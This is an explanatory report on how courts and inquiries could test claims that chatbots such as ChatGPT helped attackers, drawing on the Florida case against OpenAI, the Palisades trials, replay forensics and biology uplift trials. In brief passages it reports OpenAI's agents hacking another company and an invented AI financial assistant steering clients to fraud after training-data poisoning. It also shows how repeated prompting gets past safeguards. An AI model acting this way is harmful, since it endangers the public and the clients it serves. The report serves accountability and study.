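| Criminal investigation of OpenAI, from April 2026 | Uthmeier's office | That the company is criminally responsible for ChatGPT's replies |
| Civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, from June 2026 | Uthmeier's office | That ChatGPT is dangerous and the company hid the risks |

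Uthmeier opened the criminal investigation after what the Florida Attorney General's Office called an "initial review" of the chats. CBS News' *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role* reports his view that ChatGPT had given the gunman "significant advice". OpenAI answered that ChatGPT "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" and had given factual answers anyone could find in public sources. Both sides are describing the same messages, but they disagree about whether publicly available answers count as help. More records of what was typed would not settle that question, which is a matter for opposing experts.

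OpenAI has since used its reply as a legal argument. In October it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

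The state's civil suit is separate from the criminal investigation, which was still going on when Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reported the filing in June. In September a federal judge sent the suit back to the Florida courts, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Later that month Uthmeier asked a state judge to halt OpenAI's development of new models unless independent third parties approved it and provided safeguards. His motion goes well beyond the shooting, citing remarks by Altman, the resignation of an AI researcher and an incident in which OpenAI's software agents hacked another company, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and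 would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

Uthmeier targeted other technology companies besides OpenAI in the weeks before his election. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* describes how, in one week in October, he sought restrictions on Meta's platforms and sued the messaging service Discord. A politician with that record gains from a finding that ChatGPT helped the gunman, though the finding could still be correct.

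The three proceedings give the state conflicting interests. To win against OpenAI, Florida's lawyers would like internal documents showing that ChatGPT can worsen the condition of a lonely or suicidal user, or that managers ignored warnings about this. The same documents, which the state may now hold, could help Ikner, whom it wants executed. American juries in capital cases may consider almost anything about a defendant's circumstances that supports a lesser sentence. Since 2023 Florida has required only eight of twelve jurors to recommend death, so Ikner's lawyers would need to persuade five jurors that some of the blame lies elsewhere.

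Florida can correctly reply that there is no legal contradiction, because two parties can share responsibility for a killing and an accomplice's guilt does not excuse the shooter. But the choice between a death sentence and life imprisonment depends partly on how much blame the shooter deserves, and Uthmeier has already said publicly that a person who had written ChatGPT's replies would face a murder charge.

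The defence asked for the material in October 2026. Its motion, which WTXL quotes, covers information from the criminal investigation, the civil suit and the request to halt development, including anything favourable to Ikner on "guilt or penalty". WTXL reported that lawyers argued over the motion in court on 1 December, but it did not report a ruling.

WUWF's *The accused gunman in last year's FSU shooting* (2026) reports that a defence lawyer called the prosecution's proposed deadlines "virtually impossible", partly because of the chat logs and the investigation of OpenAI. Judge Lance Neff replied that a defendant is entitled to a fair trial, not a perfect one, but the trial has since moved from October 2026 to 8 June 2027. Campbell told WTXL that the defence still had many issues to work through, including Ikner's mental state.

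Campbell could refuse the defence's request on the grounds that the documents belong to another office and he has never seen them. Uthmeier could object that disclosure would harm an ongoing criminal investigation, or that OpenAI supplied some of the documents in confidence. A judge can resolve most of these objections by reading the disputed documents in private and releasing the relevant ones under restrictions.

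In another Florida murder case, it would be much harder to claim that the two offices are separate. The Hillsborough State Attorney's Office announced that two of Uthmeier's prosecutors would join the local team to examine the defendant's use of ChatGPT, and that the agencies would share evidence. They would also determine whether ChatGPT was "an accomplice to murder". If they decided it was, the prosecutors would have given the defendant's lawyers an argument to use.

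### The duty to disclose favourable evidence

The defence's strongest legal support comes from Brady v. Maryland, a 1963 US Supreme Court decision. John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in murder but said his companion had done the killing. Prosecutors withheld a statement in which the companion admitted the killing. The Court held that prosecutors violate due process when they withhold favourable evidence that the defendant has requested and that is material to guilt or punishment, even if they acted in good faith. Brady won a new hearing on his sentence but not on his guilt. Ikner's position closely resembles Brady's, since Ikner's lawyers are also looking for evidence that someone else contributed to the killings.

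Later decisions removed the need for a specific request and extended the duty to evidence known to the police and others acting for the government in the case. How far the duty covers evidence held by a separate office with its own investigation depends on how closely the two offices have worked together. Other countries set these limits differently.

| | United States | Canada | England and Wales |
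|---|---|---|---|
| Main source | Brady v. Maryland (1963) | R v Stinchcombe (1991) | Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 |
| What prosecutors must disclose | Evidence that favours the accused and is material to guilt or punishment | All relevant information, helpful or not, unless a privilege applies | Material that could reasonably undermine the prosecution or assist the defence |
| Evidence that prosecutors do not have themselves | Covered if the holder was acting for the government in the case | Police must pass on their files, and prosecutors must make reasonable inquiries of other agencies | Investigators must pursue reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from the suspect as well as towards them |
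| Access for the public | Varies by state; often possible in Florida | Usually only what the parties use in court | Usually only what the parties use in court; the accused may not freely pass on the rest |

Canada's rule would be the most useful for testing a claim about AI help, because the prosecutor does not first have to decide which messages favour the accused. That decision can be difficult with a chat log, since a refusal by the chatbot may hurt an accused who wants to blame it but help one who says that he was only curious and dropped the subject. An American prosecutor who has not thought of the defence's theory may in good faith overlook the evidence for it. If that evidence comes out after a conviction, the accused must show a reasonable probability that it would have changed the result.

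In all three systems, the duty is owed to the accused, not to victims' families, a provider that the police have publicly blamed, or researchers who want to know how much the AI system contributed. OpenAI could invoke it only if Florida charged the company with a crime. The accused may also not want to use what he receives, because a full log that helps him at sentencing could prove planning at trial. If he pleads guilty, much of the material may never come before a court.

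The duty to disclose also applies only when someone is prosecuted. If the attacker is dead and nobody else is charged, there is no defendant to whom police must disclose their files. This happened after the 2001 anthrax letters, when the FBI's suspect died before prosecutors could charge him. The attackers at Tumbler Ridge and Las Vegas also died. Many people who carry out mass killings do not survive them, so investigators trying to establish whether AI helped should expect to need another way to get police evidence.

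### The Palisades fire trials

A chat log can also mislead through what lawyers ask a jury to infer from it. In 2026 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles presented Jonathan Rinderknecht's ChatGPT conversations to two juries. They accused him of lighting a small fire on 1 January 2025 that smouldered underground and flared up six days later as the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people. Nobody suggested that ChatGPT had helped him, so the case has no bearing on uplift, but it shows how much weight jurors may give to conversations that prosecutors offer as evidence of a defendant's state of mind.

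Investigators reviewed thousands of conversations, and the digital records in evidence came from both Rinderknecht's phone and OpenAI, according to WSVN's *Mistrial declared after jury deadlocks in arson trial*. He used ChatGPT as a kind of diary, and in one message asked why he was angry all the time. Prosecutors also pointed to an image he had generated of a burning city and to his complaints about the rich, according to Thubron (2026) in *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs*. In June the jury split 10–2 in favour of acquittal. The Associated Press story carried by WSVN quoted one juror as saying there was not enough proof. Thubron describes a juror who talked to ChatGPT all the time herself, thought the logs proved nothing, and was angry that prosecutors had presented Rinderknecht's use of it as a character flaw.

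For the retrial in November, prosecutors dropped one charge, narrowed another and put less emphasis on the defendant's resentment of the wealthy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palisades arson case* (2026). They relied instead on location data, fire experts and new laboratory tests of whether a lighter could ignite the hillside vegetation. On 20 November, the second jury convicted him on both counts after just over two days, the Los Angeles Times' *Palisades arson retrial ends with conviction* (2026) reported.

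The two trials can't establish that the physical evidence persuaded jurors where the chats had not, because the charges, the tests and the jurors all changed between them. Prosecutors still used the chats at the retrial. While reporting the fire, Rinderknecht had asked ChatGPT whether a person would be responsible for a fire that a cigarette had started. International Business Times UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* reports that prosecutors called the question part of an alibi he was building. On its own, the question would fit equally well with a fear that he had started a fire by accident.

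That message was better evidence than the complaints about billionaires because he sent it at the time of the fire, and location data placed him near the flames. His lawyer, Steve Haney, dismissed his angry texts as "evidence of the man, not evidence of the act". This distinction is also useful in an inquiry into AI help. Messages about loneliness or rage may explain why someone attacked, but they do not show that the chatbot made the attack easier. The chatbot's replies might show that it encouraged the attacker, but that is a separate allegation and needs its own evidence.

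### Warning signs in what officials release

The easiest warning sign to spot is that only excerpts have been published. Police have to quote selectively from a log that would fill several books, so the useful questions are how many messages exist, who chose the excerpts, and whether anyone outside the investigation can read the rest. Officials who can't say how many messages there are have probably not finished examining the log. When the claim is that AI helped, excerpts that contain only the suspect's words are especially suspect, because the evidence of help is in the AI's replies.

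Announcements made before the analysis is done are harder to judge, because the public has a legitimate interest in hearing early about a new danger. After a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, police announced within a week that the driver had used ChatGPT to prepare. The announcement warned both the public and AI companies, and Mother Jones now cites the case as proof that OpenAI knew of the problem well before later attacks. But a week is only long enough to establish that he used ChatGPT. The driver was a serving special forces soldier, so estimating how much ChatGPT helped him would require finding out what he had already learned in training.

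Early conclusions can also shape later work. Haney told the second Palisades jury that investigators had settled on an open flame as the cause in August 2025, charged his client in October and requested the lighter tests only in July 2026. The jury convicted anyway, and a late test can still be sound. But investigators who have publicly committed to an answer have a reason to design a test that will confirm it. In Florida, Uthmeier made his remark about a murder charge when he announced the subpoenas for OpenAI's policies, before the company could have answered them.

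Secrecy is suspicious when a custodian claims it only for evidence that does not help its own case. One way to test a claim is to check whether the stated reason would also apply to what the custodian has already released. If police publish a suspect's worst messages but withhold the chatbot's refusals to protect a fair trial, the reason is not credible, because the messages are more prejudicial than the refusals. The reason is credible if they withhold weapons instructions and bystanders' names throughout, whichever side those passages favour. It also helps to ask whether the body that the secrecy supposedly protects has requested it. The Canadian police had not requested it when OpenAI tried to seal the Tumbler Ridge chats.

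Florida has done well on this test with the chat log, because Campbell's office released the unhelpful parts along with the rest. The documents about OpenAI are a harder case. Uthmeier's office has already publicly accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. If the state now tells Ikner's lawyers that its evidence for that accusation is too sensitive to share, Neff can compare what the state withheld with what it chose to put in its complaint.

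## Testing the finding with opposing experts

Once the parties accept that a chat log is genuine and complete, the dispute mostly shifts from what the chatbot wrote to uplift, meaning how much it added to what the attacker could have done without it. CBS News reported one description of the Florida State University log as "significant advice" and another as answers from public sources. Both can be true, because an answer can be easy to find and still be the one thing the attacker was missing.

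### What would separate help from convenience

| Evidence | Suggests substantial help | Suggests little help |
|---|---|---|
| Searches without AI | People like the attacker fail to find the answer, or find several and cannot choose | They find it in minutes |
| The attacker's earlier attempts | Repeated failures that stop after a particular reply | Success before the reply, or more failures after it |
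| The kind of reply | It combined scattered sources, or diagnosed a fault that the attacker described | It restated one well-known web page |
| Accuracy | The reply was right and the attacker followed it | The reply was wrong, or the attacker ignored it |
| Background | No relevant training | The attacker had done similar work before |

The attacker's earlier attempts are usually the best evidence, because they allow a comparison of what the same person could do with and without the AI's reply. They are also the hardest evidence to get, since they depend on physical traces and dates. It is easy to overlook whether the replies were accurate. A wrong answer may have delayed the attacker by weeks, even if it was confident and detailed enough to look like help to a lawyer or a journalist.

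The parties also need to agree on what to compare the chatbot with. A provider could argue that the attacker would have used another company's chatbot instead. If every provider may argue this, no chatbot would ever count as providing uplift, even if AI as a whole made the attack possible. Experts can avoid this problem by giving two answers, one for an attacker with no AI and one for an attacker with the other AI systems available at the time.

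### A review procedure

An adversarial review could run as follows.

1. The parties write down the questions before their experts open the log. They define what counts as a step in the attack, what counts as finding it elsewhere, and how long the searchers get. Otherwise each side can read the log first and then choose the measure that suits it.
2. Every side gets the same records in the same secure room, with no phones or network connection. A court or a neutral laboratory should run the room, and someone should check the experts' notes for dangerous content before they leave.
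3. Experts score the replies for accuracy, detail and usefulness to a beginner. A coordinator hires some of them without telling them which side asked for the work, and mixes the attacker's replies with passages from websites and textbooks in the same plain format.
4. Searchers without AI try to find the same information.
5. Technicians replay the attacker's prompts on the preserved model.
6. The experts publish what they agree on, what they dispute, and what evidence would settle each dispute. Dangerous details go in a sealed annex.

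Each expert should record a score before seeing anyone else's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk became much closer after they saw the results of a laboratory trial and one another's forecasts. They may have learned from each other, or just shifted towards the group's view. Keeping the first scores lets readers see how much the experts disagreed before they talked.

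The comparison with searchers is easy to get wrong because someone who has read the log knows which words to search for, and the attacker may have learned those words from the chatbot. The searchers should therefore know only the attacker's goal and what the attacker already knew. There should be several of them, with education similar to the attacker's. For a biological or chemical attack, they would also need vetting and supervision because they would be looking for dangerous information.

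Keeping AI away from the searchers also takes work, because ordinary search engines now put AI summaries above their results. The laboratory trial that the forecasters saw, described below, blocked AI tools on participants' devices and the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in its internet-only group reported occasionally using AI to help with the study.

### Replaying the conversation

A replay is useful for testing whether a chatbot's reply was typical, because a single log shows only what the chatbot wrote that time. The provider may describe a dangerous answer as a freak result, while the victims' lawyers say the system gave such answers routinely.

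To replay a conversation, technicians need the model version, hidden instructions, filter thresholds and settings that a good preservation order will have saved. The most important settings are the temperature, which controls how varied the replies are, and the seed, a number that starts the random process. If the chatbot drew on saved memories from earlier chats, or on documents and web pages, the technicians need those as they were on the day of the conversation. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* adds model routing to this list, which is the provider's choice of which of several models handles a request.

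The experts should give the model the real conversation up to each message and generate only the next reply. If they let a new conversation run on, one different answer near the start can change everything after it.

Replay tests also need many runs. Suppose technicians replay a question 200 times, and the model refuses 190 times and answers 10 times. The observed answer rate is 5%, and the true rate probably lies between about 3% and 9%. At a 5% rate, someone who asks 20 times in separate conversations has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). The provider and the families could therefore both be right if the provider reports that its safeguards worked 95% of the time and the families report that a persistent user would probably have got through. The published finding should give both numbers, along with how many times the attacker tried.

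A replay on a different model can understate or overstate how much the AI helped. Providers tend to tighten safeguards after an attack, so the current version may refuse a question that the old one answered. It may also be more capable and give a better answer than the attacker received. If the provider has retired the old model and kept no copy, technicians can test only a substitute.

Even when a provider produces what it says is the old model, outsiders have to take its word unless someone recorded a digital fingerprint of the model at the time. Technicians can partly check the claim by calculating how likely the logged replies are under the model they were given, since a language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it could produce next. If another version makes the same replies far more likely, they probably have the wrong model. Failing to reproduce a reply word for word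 is much weaker evidence of a mismatch, because random variation can also cause it.

If the model is no longer available, experts can still assess uplift by judging whether the recorded replies were accurate and whether the information in them was hard to find elsewhere. Blame is harder to assess, because they can no longer measure how often the safeguards failed.

### Three depths of access

*AI Forensics* sorts investigations by how far into the AI system the investigator can look.

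| Depth | What the experts have | What they could establish after an attack | What they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | The inputs and outputs only | How useful the replies were, and how the model answers similar questions now | Whether it is the same model, and why it answered |
| Grey box | Also the provider's operating logs, hidden instructions and configuration | Which safeguards ran, and whether they worked as configured | What the model learned in training |
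| White box | Also the model's weights and training data | Whether dangerous material was in the training data, and whether anyone had altered the model | Usually, a certain cause for one reply |

The paper illustrates the difference with an invented case in which an AI financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider, with white-box access, traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples. The firm that deployed the assistant can show that a suspect document in its files does not reproduce the behaviour. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved badly, but by then the provider has updated the model, and the regulator cannot determine the cause.

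Experts can answer most questions about uplift with the complete log and black-box access to the right model. They need grey-box access to tell whether the safeguards failed or the provider had set them loosely. White-box access is worth pressing for when the dispute is about training, for example if the provider says it removed dangerous biology from the training data but the model's replies suggest otherwise.

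Experts on both sides need the same depth of access to the AI system, whatever that depth is. If the provider's expert can examine the weights but the families' expert can use only a public chatbot, the families' expert can raise doubts but cannot test the provider's answers. Ezell and colleagues suggest that providers offer people investigating severe incidents special connections to their systems, with technical support. Opposing experts could use the same connections.

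### The 2001 anthrax letters

The investigation of the 2001 anthrax attacks is a good guide to what outside experts can do when investigators hold both the evidence and a theory of who was responsible. The attacks didn't involve AI, and the scientific questions were about bacteria.

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. The FBI identified the spores as the Ames strain, which laboratories around the world used for research. It collected 1,070 samples of the strain from 20 laboratories and paid contractors to test them for four mutations found in the letters. Eight of the 1,059 usable samples had all four. The FBI concluded that the spores descended from a flask called RMR-1029, kept by Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory in Maryland.

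The government had already been publicly wrong about another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the US attorney general named as a "person of interest" in 2002. In 2008 it paid him $5.82 million to settle a lawsuit and then cleared him. Ivins died in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no defence expert tested the science at trial.

The FBI then asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review its scientific methods. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), committee members serve unpaid and must meet conflict-of-interest standards, and outside reviewers check their reports. But the committee worked under a contract with the FBI. The Justice Department closed the case on 19 February 2010, after the fourth of the committee's seven meetings, and concluded that Ivins had acted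 alone.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from the flask RMR-1029 but did not prove it. Some of the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the investigators had not rigorously explored that possibility. The Justice Department, by contrast, had written that the flask was "conclusively identified as the parent material".

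The National Research Council committee also disagreed with the department about skill, the point closest to a dispute over AI. The department said the purity of the spores meant that the sender "must have possessed significant technical skill". The committee found no scientific basis for estimating the skill needed, and thought the preparation could have taken anything from two or three days to several months. After an attack in which AI might have helped, both sides would be tempted to argue from the weapon itself that a beginner could or could not have made it alone. But experts cannot use the material to work out how much of the skill came from a chatbot if they cannot tell from it how much skill was needed.

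The FBI gave the committee a lot of material but controlled what it saw. The committee began with about 9,000 pages and no written explanation of why the FBI had ordered each test. Samples from the same set often had different code numbers in different documents, and some passages were redacted. The FBI always responded to questions, though sometimes tersely, and it deflected some by saying they intruded on the criminal investigation. In December 2010, near the end of the review, it supplied another 641 pages, including laboratory notebooks and reports of scientific review meetings.

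The committee's remit excluded fingerprints, handwriting, behavioural evidence and the question of anyone's guilt. It also saw no classified material. Officials told it only in November 2010 that some relevant information was classified. The committee did not pursue it because time was short and because it had agreed with the FBI that the public would be able to read everything it considered. Some of that information concerned an overseas site where investigators suspected a terrorist group of producing anthrax. Tests there had found inconsistent traces of Ames DNA but no bacteria that would grow. The committee therefore knew least about the evidence most likely to point to a different source, and it recommended a further review.

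In a secure room, the committee could have read the classified files, but the public could not have checked its reasoning against them. Reviewers examining an AI's role in an attack would face the same choice when the AI's replies contain weapons instructions. They could rely only on evidence they can publish, or read everything and ask the public to trust some of their conclusions. A sealed annex is a compromise that works better if experts for both sides have signed it.

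The committee also struggled to establish which claims it was supposed to test. The FBI had not given it a written list of scientific conclusions, and FBI officials' presentations differed from the Justice Department's public statements. This is a practical reason to make the parties write down their claims first.

In their joint *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches*, the two agencies praised the committee and said that "the totality of the investigative process" had determined the outcome. This was partly fair, because the committee had not examined the interviews, searches and emails, and science rarely solves a crime by itself. But the agencies were now claiming less for the science than "conclusively identified", a phrase they did not defend.

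The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the genetic tests more closely. *Anthrax* (2014) found that the four contractors' tests were generally sound, but that each contractor had developed its tests differently and one had skipped a step that checks whether a test meets its user's requirements. The FBI had not rigorously controlled how laboratories took their samples, and had not calculated how uncertain the results were. Scientists also did not understand well enough how the mutations arise. GAO took no position on whether the FBI had the right man. The FBI agreed with GAO's recommendations and created a post for a senior statistician.

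Both reviews were neutral rather than adversarial checks on one side's work, and they came seven or more years after the investigation began. An expert for Ivins would have had good reason to raise the possibility of independent mutations while the FBI was still designing its tests. The reviewers did benefit from the fact that the spores still existed, so scientists could test them again with better methods. The committee urged the government to keep the spores. This advantage is easy to lose with AI, because a provider that deletes an old model leaves nothing comparable to retest.

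### What a trial can and cannot add

Experts on uplift will want to cite controlled trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one conducted in a real biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose the materials so that nobody could make anything dangerous.

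An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no scientific instructions. The researchers registered their main measure before the work began, and the people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could explain the gap. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

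So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had expected 18.8% of participants to finish without AI and 40.4% with it. The result therefore does not prove that AI is no help to beginners in the laboratory, although a provider's lawyer could summarise it that way.

The families' lawyer might prefer *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), which reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that allowed a comparison. Those tasks were done on a computer. The two results are compatible if AI helps people answer questions much more than it helps them work with their hands. Opposing experts can usefully ask where the attacker was stuck. The computer trial is the closer match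 if the attacker was stuck on planning, and the laboratory trial is closer if the problem was work at the bench.

Neither trial can show whether AI made the difference for a particular attacker. Suppose 5% of beginners succeed with AI and 6% succeed without it. Most of those who succeed with AI might have succeeded anyway. But if AI helps some people succeed and misleads others into failing, it is possible that everyone who succeeded with it would have failed without it. The totals are the same in both cases, so a particular attacker may have succeeded only because of a chatbot even if AI's average effect is zero or slightly negative.

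The participants' circumstances also differed from an attacker's. They could not study at home or ask anyone for help, while a real attacker might have a year and an accomplice. The laboratory supplied their equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. The models in the trial ran without their safety classifiers, which most attackers would have to get past.

The trial also gives a reason to be cautious about users' judgments of how much AI helped them. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to believe it was helping them less, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped. A surviving attacker's opinion of the chatbot's usefulness would therefore be weak evidence, even if the attacker had no reason to lie.

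Trials of AI models go out of date quickly. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, counted four new frontier models launched while it was running. Participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, re-examined the participants' chats. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* reports that the 2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Bad advice therefore probably contributed to the weak result, and newer models give less of it. The trial is reasonable evidence about an attacker who used a chatbot in the summer of 2025, but much weaker evidence about one who used a chatbot in late 2026.

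### An invented example with thirty steps

Suppose experts for both sides agree that an attack required 30 steps. The log contains AI replies relevant to 12 of them. A searcher without AI finds the information for 9 of those 12 in an hour, which leaves 3 in dispute.

The families' lawyer can say the chatbot helped with 12 of the 30 steps, or 40% of the attack, while the provider's lawyer can say it contributed 3 steps, or 10%. Neither figure measures uplift, because the steps are not equally hard and failing at one may be enough to stop the attack. The provider can fairly point to the 18 steps with no sign of AI help as evidence of a capable attacker, provided the log is complete.

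The experts now concentrate on the three disputed steps. They give ten searchers a full day each and look at what police found.

| Disputed step | Searchers who found the answer | Other evidence | What the experts conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two published methods | 8 of 10 | The attacker had bookmarked one of them before asking | The reply saved a little time |
| Deciding the order of two operations | 3 of 10 | The reply was wrong, and the attacker followed a forum post instead | The reply did not help |
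| Finding out why an attempt had failed | 0 of 10 | Three failures before the reply, and a success two days after it | The reply probably mattered a great deal |

The experts' dispute has now narrowed from twelve steps to one. The provider's expert may still say that the attacker would have worked out the fault in another month, and the families' expert that the attacker would have given up. A replay cannot settle that, but messages from the time might, if the attacker had written to someone about quitting or had already ordered parts for a different approach. If there are no such messages, the experts should report that they disagree on this step, which is more useful to a court or an inquiry than a choice between 40% and 10%.

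The experts should also report how long the searches took, not only whether they succeeded. The searcher needed an hour to find the nine steps. That is little time for someone with months to prepare, but it may be long enough for someone less committed to lose interest.

### Finding the experts

Parties to a lawsuit normally hire their own experts, who may favor the side paying them. American federal judges can also appoint an expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Both sides may question that expert and still call their own. Judges seldom use this power, partly because they expect the parties to supply the evidence and partly because a jury may treat the opinion of the court's expert as decisive.

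Appointing experts makes more sense when many cases depend on the same science. In 1996 the judge managing thousands of American lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review whether the implants caused disease of the immune system and connective tissue. Two years later the scientists reported that the evidence did not show that the implants caused such disease. A similar panel could answer the technical questions common to dozens of suits against an AI provider, such as how often a given model refused a given kind of request. Each attacker's training, attempts and equipment would still need to be examined separately.

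The harder problem is finding people with the right knowledge and no tie to a provider. Few people have measured uplift in a laboratory. METR says the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for more than a year. It also says the main obstacle to more trials is a lack of skilled staff, not money. One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with the trial's design and operations. The researchers declared no competing interests, and the funders had no authority over the design. Nothing suggests that these ties shaped the result, but a strict ban on any tie to a provider could exclude most of the people who know how to do this work.

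Providers have also produced much of the other evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some of them using a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Outside grading is a useful check, but only the provider of a commercial model can supply a version without safeguards, so even an independent trial may need the provider's cooperation.

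A court could split the work so that fewer people need every qualification. A biologist or chemist who knows nothing about AI companies can judge whether a reply is correct, and a statistician can design the searches and calculate the uncertainty. Professional societies can help find these experts. Amstat News' *GAO to FBI* describes how a committee of the American Statistical Association reviewed both GAO's planned methods and its draft report on the anthrax tests. Only the replay and the examination of the model's internals need an AI specialist, and for those a court may have to accept someone who once worked for a provider or whose research a provider has funded. The court should require full disclosure and pair that person with a specialist chosen by the other side. A specialist from a rival AI company may also be biased, since the rival may want its competitor to lose or may fear that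 the same finding will one day apply to its own product.

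## Choosing an inquiry body that answers to neither side

Opposing experts need someone to appoint them, get them the records and publish their conclusions. A court can do all of this, but many attacks never lead to a trial that covers whether AI helped.

Prosecutors cannot try an attacker who is dead or out of their reach. Britain has charged three men over a 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury. 5 Essex Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report published* (2025) describes them as suspected Russian military intelligence officers, and Russia refuses to extradite them.

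Civil suits often settle. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several suits brought by families of teenagers who had died by suicide or harmed themselves, so no jury decided what the chatbots had contributed. A settlement can suit everyone in the case because it spares the family years of litigation and the company a public finding.

Even a full trial may not settle whether AI helped in an attack, because a court decides only the issues that the parties bring to it. Holliday (2026) reported in *‘I shot them’* that US prosecutors in October charged a man from Washington State with conspiring with the Tumbler Ridge attacker. His jury will decide whether he joined a plot, and ChatGPT's part in it will matter only if one side raises it. A civil jury may also give no reasons, so a finding that a provider was negligent may not show whether the jury thought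 the chatbot taught the attacker something or only that the company should have called the police.

### Six tests for an inquiry body

An inquiry body doesn't have to decide guilt or damages, so it can ask directly whether AI helped. Whether anyone should believe its answer depends on six things:

- Who appoints and pays its members, and whether that person can stop the work. A British minister can close an inquiry early after consulting its chair, according to Blake Morgan's *Public inquiry final report and findings*. In January 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, while the board was examining Chinese intrusions into American phone companies.
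- Whether it can compel people to produce records and testify, including people in other countries.
- Whether it has technical staff. Without them, it has to accept the provider's explanation of the provider's own logs.
- Whether it can hear secret evidence, such as chatbot replies that are too dangerous to read out in public.
- Whether it can protect witnesses from having their evidence used against them. An employee who decided not to call the police has every reason to say little while lawsuits are pending.
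- Whether it must publish its findings, including the ones that embarrass whoever appointed it.

| Body | Who appoints and pays | Power to compel | Technical staff | Secret evidence | Protection for witnesses | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia inquest | The provincial coroners service | Yes, but weak outside Canada | Outside experts | The chief coroner has promised open evidence | Prosecutors generally cannot use their answers against them | The jury's findings are public |
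| UK statutory inquiry | A government minister | Yes, within the UK | Hired for each inquiry | Yes | They need not incriminate themselves | Required, but some material can stay secret |
| US National Transportation Safety Board | The president and Senate choose its members; Congress pays | Yes, within the US | Permanent | Limited protection for trade secrets and cockpit recordings | No immunity, but nobody can use the board's report in a damages suit | Required |
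| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Member states | Depends in practice on the state concerned | Permanent inspectors and a network of laboratories | Yes | It can conceal their identities | It reports to member states and usually publishes a version |
| EU scientific panel on AI | The European Commission | Only through the Commission | The members are experts | Yes | No special protection | Limited |

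None of these bodies passes every test. Subpoena power is the hardest to do without, because an inquiry can hire engineers after it starts but cannot give itself that power. After a gunman killed 22 people in Nova Scotia in April 2020, the Canadian and provincial governments announced a review that could not compel anyone to testify. The victims' families protested, and within a week the two governments replaced it with a full public inquiry.

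### Secret hearings and the Sturgess inquiry

In March 2018 attackers tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. They left behind a bottle of it disguised as perfume. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with Skripal, came into contact with the poison and died on 8 July. AI played no part in the attack, and the main question was who had ordered it. The case is useful because the official inquiry had to deal with chemical weapons evidence that the government would not disclose in public.

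The investigation into Dawn Sturgess's death began as an inquest. Doughty Street Chambers' *Putin authorised Skripal attack which caused Dawn Sturgess death* reports that the first coroner decided not to investigate Russia's responsibility fully, and that a court quashed that decision. A wider investigation needed intelligence material, which an inquest could not consider in secret. The government therefore replaced the inquest with a statutory inquiry, which could exclude the public, the press and most core participants (the people and organisations with a formal role), according to The National Archives' *Records of the Dawn Sturgess (Lord Hughes) Independent Inquiry*. Lord Hughes, a former Supreme Court judge, chaired it.

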